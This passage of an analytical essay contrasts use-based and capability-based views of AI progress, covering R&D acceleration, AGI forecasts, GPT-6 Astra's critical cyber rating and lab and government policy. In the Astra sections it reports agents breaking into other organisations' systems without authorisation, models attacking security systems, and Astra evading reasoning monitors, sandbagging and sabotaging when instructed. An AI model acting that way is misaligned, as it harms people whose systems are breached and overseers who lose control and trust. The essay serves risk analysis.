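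Anthropic's figures show why it is hard to choose between the two approaches. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In an internal survey, the typical employee estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. METR's later estimate for research at the company as a whole was 1.9 times. These multiples shrink as the measure gets closer to what forecasters want to know, which is how much faster better models arrive.

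A standard formula, known as Amdahl's law, explains most of this drop. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of s, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it four times as fast. The whole project then goes 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast, because people would still spend as long choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and arguing about the results. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a Romanian news article, reports a real case in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system improved a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by about 1%.

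### What Google DeepMind reported

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) directly tests the reply. It reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in one heading, then finds that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so people were still involved in about 88% of changes. People also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs went wrong. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test.

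DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index built from 92 tests. Before April 2026, the index rose by 0.091 points a month. Afterwards it rose by 0.118 points a month, which is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment.

This is weaker evidence against acceleration than the heading suggests. Half a year of releases gives so few data points that a real speed-up of 30% could easily fail a significance test. The report also relied on a survey of 12 senior staff, and self-reports are often unreliable. The figures seem to rule out a dramatic acceleration at DeepMind by September, but they are consistent with either no acceleration or a moderate one.

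People at Google were already describing progress differently. In the same month, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. Then in late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. The Hong Kong news report *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (unwire.hk, 2026) notes that the interview included no figure for the size of the effect.

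The two statements may not conflict. Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, and something may have changed between September and November. Kavukcuoglu also used "self-improvement" broadly, to include AI helping researchers design, train and debug models, and DeepMind's October report had already found AI doing some of that. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu listed research investment, computing infrastructure and custom chips among Google's advantages, much as the October report had credited money and computing power for Argon.

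Each statement was also convenient for whoever made it. Finding a large acceleration in the safety report would have meant a higher risk rating, while an executive whose lab is catching up with its rivals benefits from saying that its models improve themselves. The October report deserves more weight because it contains numbers that other people can dispute. A similar index for the later models would show whether Kavukcuoglu is right.

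### Can AI choose good experiments?

Amdahl's law implies that research speeds up most when AI takes over the work people still do, and much of that work is deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability separately from coding. It gave each model eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. The model described an experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next, with up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. At least two of the 24 human experts recruited attempted each problem with the same coding agent and budget, but they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

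The main score is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human attempts. Among the leading models, this ratio had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

So AI can already outperform experts at part of the work that DeepMind still described as mainly human. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time in the same study and compared only the quality of the final results, the models' scores relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. A slightly better researcher can still save a great deal of computing time on a problem where the last small improvement takes most of it. A company short of chips would care about that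 saving, while someone waiting for discoveries that people could not make would care more about the final results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their fast trend into the AI Futures Model. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and its probability that better research judgement alone would make progress self-reinforcing rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that their tasks resemble research inside the leading labs. They deliberately chose problems whose results come quickly and are easy to check. Other research questions, such as whether a new training method will still work at a hundred times the scale, are slow and hard to check.

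Jaffe and Sherburn's models also never had to choose the problem, and other studies suggest AI is worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best-known model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and other researchers would score an estimated 77%. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals using only papers available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on the concrete approaches. Both tests treat human preferences as the right answer, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would count as a failure. TasteVal's scores depend only on how well the experiments worked, so it is a stronger test, but of a narrower ability.

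*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. It proposes tracking other measures, including the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than people. If AI were replacing researchers, that share should rise, but it also rises when a company buys more chips to train larger models.

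The reply rebuts the claim that AI progress must wait for the wider economy, because research at Anthropic seems to have sped up while most firms were still working out what to buy. Whether this speedup will lead to further speedups is a separate question, and neither DeepMind's index nor TasteVal's final scores show that happening yet.

A later acceleration would also make little difference to when horizons reach one month. Suppose that horizons double every 131 days until they reach a 40-hour working week, and twice as fast after that. Only two doublings remain before the one-month mark, so it arrives four or five months earlier. The disagreement is about how long the steps after that mark will take. Greenblatt allowed years for them, but someone who expects a strong feedback loop would allow months. Even then, a superhuman AI researcher would not have changed how hospitals work unless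 it was also good at persuading them to change.

### The June 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier prediction questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI, and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

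The milestone requires a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile human professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The Institute asked for the year in which more than half of its panel would agree that such a system exists.

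The dates also assume that the panel reaches this agreement before 2100, which the median respondent in each group considered 80% likely. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% to remove the assumption gives about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% around 2057, although combining medians is only approximate. A report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore overstates their confidence.

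The same people expected rapid progress on software. The median expert expected a model to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. They also expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of just over three hours for Mythos Preview. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from there, so even at Greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days, a model would reach it around the end of 2026, several years before the experts' median date. Since they were so much too cautious about software, their date for AGI probably isn't exactly right either, but the two questions are too different for the software error to show how much that date should change.

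A system that outperforms top professionals in every office job also outperforms them in most, so AI can't reach the stricter milestone before the looser one. It will usually reach the stricter one later, because the date for "every" depends on the slowest occupation. Imagine 100 occupations, each with a 95% chance that AI will master it by 2035. If one breakthrough would let AI master them all, the chance of mastering every one is also 95%. If each needs a separate advance, with independent chances, it is 0.6%. People who think of intelligence as one general ability will lean towards the first figure and give less weight to the word "every", while those who think each job has its own obstacles will lean towards the second.

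Platforms that pay out or keep score on predictions need a milestone they can check, and checkable milestones tend to be easier to reach. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026, forecasters on one such platform, Metaculus, predicted AGI in about 2033, using a definition that is easier to meet than many others. In 2020 they had predicted about 2070. Part of the 17-year gap between 2033 and the Institute's 2050 comes from the easier definition, so treating the two dates as forecasts of the same event would exaggerate the disagreement.

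Individual forecasters have also changed their dates as the news changed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks a group of them and shows that in 2025 only one, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

Even the Institute's strict milestone does not require anyone to use the system. Under its cost limit, an AI accountant could count towards AGI even if it cost five times what a human accountant is paid.

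## Why the two approaches give different conclusions about risk and policy

People who judge AI by its use tend to look for harm where people have put a system to work, and they expect more of it as more people do so. An AI accountant that no firm uses, for example, can't get anyone's tax return wrong. People who judge AI by its capability also worry about what a model could help a criminal do, or could do with nobody directing it, even before its developer has sold any access to it.

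### Harm with and without customers

If AI's effects depend on how people use it, the main risks are mistakes, misuse and bad deployment, such as a hospital letting a model rank patients by urgency without testing it on the hospital's own cases. The harm depends on how many people use the system and how carefully they check its output, so a better model can do more damage than a worse one. If a model gets 5% of insurance claims wrong and staff who check every claim catch 90% of its mistakes, 0.5% of claims still go out wrong. If the next model gets only 1% wrong but the firm stops checking, 1% of claims go out wrong, twice as many as before.

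Harms of this kind are hard to foresee from the technology alone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after GPT-5 came out, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that AI companions and the effects of models that flatter their users surprised most observers. The election manipulation that many had predicted did not materialise. They also cite a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what 2026 would be like. He was very accurate about the technology but, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about its social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning policies that help institutions adapt quickly to harms nobody predicted.

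If AI's impact depends on what models can do rather than how widely they are used, harm can come before widespread adoption, partly because attackers can tolerate far more failure than customers can. An agent that succeeds on 5% of its jobs is useless to almost any firm. But if it can break into 5% of the networks it tries, an attacker who uses it on 60 networks has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. A model can also do damage during development if it can escape the environment where its developer trains or tests it.

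### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is what a system can do when someone lets it try. Its power to change things depends on what it can reach, such as networks, bank accounts, machinery and people who act on its advice. A model that could run a power station has no control over one until an operator connects it. They think that worries about AGI and catastrophe often confuse capability with power, and that separating them removes the idea of a critical point after which humans could no longer keep control.

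Their advice on safety follows from this. In the guide, they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so companies, institutions and governments have many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore worry less about the speed of AI progress, even if AI begins to improve itself. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, holds that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In the guide, they go further and write that control doesn't seem particularly hard, even without alignment (training a system to behave in line with human values and expectations).

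One objection to relying on limits outside an AI system is that those limits are mostly people's decisions, and people have reason to give a more useful agent more power by relaxing them. A firm that gets good results from an agent may let it send emails, then make payments, then work overnight without supervision. Competitors that refuse to do the same fall behind. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that control without alignment is enough.

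Anthropic's staff, for example, rely on monitoring tools that may work well, but they do so because their agents were already producing too much useful work for people to review in full.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still holds despite the reply, because an agent can't use a payment system that nobody has connected it to. The distinction helps managers and regulators focus on permissions, but it doesn't show that people will refuse to grant them. A business gives up nothing by keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, but a coding agent can't do most of its job without access to the company's code.

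### Dangerous without being AGI

Some people doubt that large language models are on the way to AGI, so they conclude that the danger must be distant. Thane Ruthenis has the same doubt but disagrees that it means the danger must be distant.

In a comment under Zvi's September 2025 post, Ruthenis asks readers to imagine an infinitely large flowchart that lists every possible sequence of observations and the actions a general intelligence would take in response. The flowchart does no reasoning, but if run on an unlimited computer, it would behave exactly like a general intelligence and be just as dangerous. A very large but finite flowchart would be an imperfect imitation, and a smaller one would be worse. Ruthenis thinks that LLMs similarly lack the structure of a general intelligence, but that a big enough one could imitate it well enough to kill everyone.

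Ruthenis also described a more immediate route, in which METR's trend continues until models can do tasks that take more than a month. The models may then become transformative within the decade. They might automate the current kind of AI research and produce a model capable of eradicating humanity, which Ruthenis would still not call an AGI. Ruthenis gave about a 20% chance to a group of outcomes that includes both this one and LLMs becoming transformative without killing anyone.

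Ruthenis considered these outcomes unlikely because computing power would probably run out first. The claim that LLMs lack the right structure supports this, since it implies that imitation needs more computing power than the real thing would. But nobody knows how much more. Ruthenis was "eyeballing the current trends" in September 2025, and METR's time horizons have since grown faster than before. Anyone who relies on this argument for reassurance needs an estimate of how big a dangerous imitator would have to be, and Ruthenis didn't claim to have estimated this.

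Ruthenis concluded that policy should be largely the same whether or not LLMs are real general intelligences. This seems right, and the case is even stronger for less extreme harms, because a system that is good enough at breaking into computers is dangerous even if it can't imitate a whole mind.

### GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company assesses dangerous abilities and what safeguards they require. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

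- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working attacks for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome. During that test, Astra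 found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web page file.

People who judge AI by its use can point out that this is a specialised skill. Business Standard called the results "narrow by design", though it also saw in them the ability to pursue a goal unsupervised that Astra showed on other tests. Security teams already do this kind of work and could use Astra to fix flaws before criminals find them. OpenAI's response also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. It limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and added monitors that can stop unauthorised activity. These measures restrict what people can do with Astra and what it can do by itself, without removing the skill.

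People who judge AI by its capability can point out that OpenAI considered Astra potentially dangerous before the model had any outside customers. OpenAI said severe harm could come from malicious people using the model or from the model taking unauthorised actions itself, and noted that the second risk also applies during development. In several incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents took actions nobody had authorised, including breaking into other organisations' systems. After one of these incidents, OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

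Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an agent with a network connection is already deployed, even during a test. Their distinction between capability and power would then still hold, because the agents needed that connection to do any damage, and OpenAI's remedies included isolating its training systems. But if deployment begins inside the lab, rules that apply only when a product goes on sale come too late.

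OpenAI's figures suggest that its safeguards improved a lot but can still be bypassed. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, so this is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed, but it shows why a refusal rate that sounds high can be too low against a persistent attacker.

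OpenAI also built a test, modelled on one of the incidents, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but if the test had 100 runs, zero failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

At least one way of controlling a model without aligning it, monitoring the reasoning it writes out before it acts, became less reliable as OpenAI's models became more capable, as *AI 2027* would predict. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. However, OpenAI found these problems mainly by instructing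 Astra to misbehave, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Other controls, such as isolation and limits on access, don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

Neither condition for the Critical rating requires general intelligence, so the rating could apply even if Jon Martindale is right that Astra isn't AGI. He called it "another improved coding model" in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

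### What GPT-5 could tell policymakers

White House official Sriram Krishnan claimed that GPT-5 had disproved the idea that AGI was imminent. Zvi objected that one release can't show this. He compared such claims to telling someone in 1911 that their 1906 warning of a growing risk of war between the great powers had been a fever dream because no war had come yet.

The verdict also depended on which model OpenAI named "GPT-5", even though the name didn't affect how close AGI was. Prinz, a commentator whom Zvi quotes, pointed out that OpenAI could have waited about four months and given the name to the more powerful model that had reached gold-medal standard in mathematics and programming olympiads.

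Krishnan's conclusion required very strong evidence. Suppose an official had thought there was a 20% chance of AGI within a few years. To lower that to 1%, the official would have to consider a release like GPT-5 about 25 times as likely if AGI was far away as if it was near. But GPT-5 was close to METR's trend, so people who expected rapid progress had little reason to be surprised by it. The release justified a small reduction in the 20%, and perhaps a large reduction in the chance of AGI within six months. Zvi thought Krishnan had a reasonable point about that shorter period.

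Narayanan and Kapoor, whose view Krishnan's remark might seem to support, expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic people are to their view. When interest in their essay surged after GPT-5, they wrote that readers who had adopted their view out of disappointment might not have understood it.

This protects them from overreacting to the news, but it also makes their view hard to test with new models. They still accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

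### The call to slow down in September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, nine days after Astra's release. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* quotes his main reason for pacing the frontier: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His other reason was the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. Neither reason depends on claiming that AGI has arrived or that AI has changed the wider economy.

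Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same access as its internal risk teams. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he also wanted exemptions from antitrust law, which might otherwise stop competitors from agreeing on a slower pace. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that they needed to slow down, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the proposal for independent auditors. Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI but didn't think companies had to wait for an exemption or a new law. In July, 1,134 AI lab employees had already signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of development.

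Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes Altman saying that "pacing" did not mean "stopping". He expected progress to remain rapid, but slower than it could be, because safety checks and monitoring are expensive.

Critics questioned the motives behind the call. The investor Michael Burry called it self-serving, since a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors and warnings of danger are good publicity before a share sale. He also doubted that the technology was AGI, though Amodei's argument didn't depend on that. The publicity explanation doesn't fit OpenAI well, at least in the short term, because Altman said on the day Amodei's essay appeared that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety concerns. It fits Anthropic better, since Anthropic went public two months later.

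David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, made the better objection that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought their unreleased models were dangerous, they could slow down without asking for special regulatory treatment. OpenAI had just done this with Astra. But a company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to catch up, which Amodei believes happened when Anthropic held back Mythos. Slowing down alone is therefore possible but hard to sustain, which is why Amodei wanted the companies to be able to coordinate.

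### The US administration's position

President Trump rejected the call the next day. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump allowed that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen. He also said "whoever wins with AI wins" and stressed the American lead over China.

On 29 September, Trump dropped the word "artificial" as well, with an order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. At about the same time, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

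By 3 December 2026 the accord had some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety. By then they will also announce how they will introduce controls that stop models accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. They committed to meet minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date.

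The administration still opposes stricter rules. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing bills that Trump could veto. These bills could require independent safety assessments and clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*.

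In fifteen months, the White House went from an official, Krishnan, saying that imminent AGI had been disproved to President Trump saying that Americans had "just invented" superintelligence. Its opposition to strict regulation hardly changed. Although the two statements came from different people and the accord is a real addition, the administration's view of how advanced AI is doesn't seem to have determined its policy. Competition with China and the hope of economic growth explain that policy better, and both can justify fast development whether AGI is near or far.

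### Measures both sides accept

Some of the people who disagree most about AGI agree on policy. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who wrote *AI 2027*, with Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

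Both sides define "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply. They broadly agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that things would not be normal at all if it arrived within a decade. *AI 2027* considers strong AGI within a decade more likely than not, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require slow feedback from the real world.

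The table lists some of the measures they all support. Each way of thinking about risk provides its own reason for them.

| Measure | Reason if harm comes through use | Reason if harm comes through capability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors test models during and after training | Customers learn where a system fails | Auditors can find dangerous abilities before release |
| Current AI gets no autonomous control over critical systems | Mistakes there could hurt many people | A misaligned system can't use them to gain power |
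| Companies disclose capabilities, safeguards and incidents | Other users can avoid the same failures | A company can't easily hide a rapid acceleration |
| Governments build their own technical expertise | Regulators can follow how people use AI | Officials can recognise a dangerous model |
| Governments help AI spread through the economy | More people benefit, and society learns its weaknesses | Defenders get better tools against AI-enabled attacks |

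The joint authors also accept that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They differ on how long other safeguards will hold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control mechanisms to help manage the effects of AI, while *AI 2027* expects those mechanisms to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

Slowing frontier development isn't among the policies both sides accept. People who fear a rapid acceleration inside a lab have a strong reason to want a slowdown, while people who think risks arise mainly at deployment have little. The White House accord falls short even of the shared policies, because both sides want the law to protect whistleblowers better and to require companies to disclose their safety measures.

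These opponents can agree and still be wrong. They correctly thought models could soon master even ARC-AGI-3, which happened within a year. But they also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks too cautious, at least for mathematics, because an internal OpenAI model had found a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem by September 2026.

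### How much the dates should change plans

Most of the shared measures make sense whether AGI is six years away or fifteen. Greenblatt likewise thinks moderate differences in timelines have little effect on what people should do, although a big rise in the chance of very short timelines would have a large one. Greenblatt considers AGI within ten years likely enough to justify strong action now.

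Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares strategies by multiplying the probability of each possible timeline by how much good a strategy would do on that timeline. Suppose a government can fund only one of two projects. An emergency team to oversee automated AI research helps only if the automation happens within three years, and a training programme for safety engineers helps only if it happens later. If the team would do twice as much good in the first case as the programme would in the second, the team is the better choice if the chance of automation within three years is above one in three.

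If the chance of automation is the same every year, a median of 15 years implies a 13% chance within three years, and a median of 6 years implies 29%. Both are below one in three, so the government should choose the training programme either way. If the chance within three years were 50%, it should choose the emergency team.

Some plans do depend on the median. On the same assumption, the chance that automation is still more than 20 years away is about 40% with a median of 15 years and 10% with a median of 6. That difference should matter to someone funding research that will take 20 years to produce results. But most governments and companies that are now deciding what to do about AI have shorter plans, and for them Greenblatt's advice seems sound. Greenblatt wouldn't put much effort into settling most disagreements about timelines, but thinks it is worth arguing hard when there seems to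 be a large chance of automation very soon, such as more than 25% within two years.
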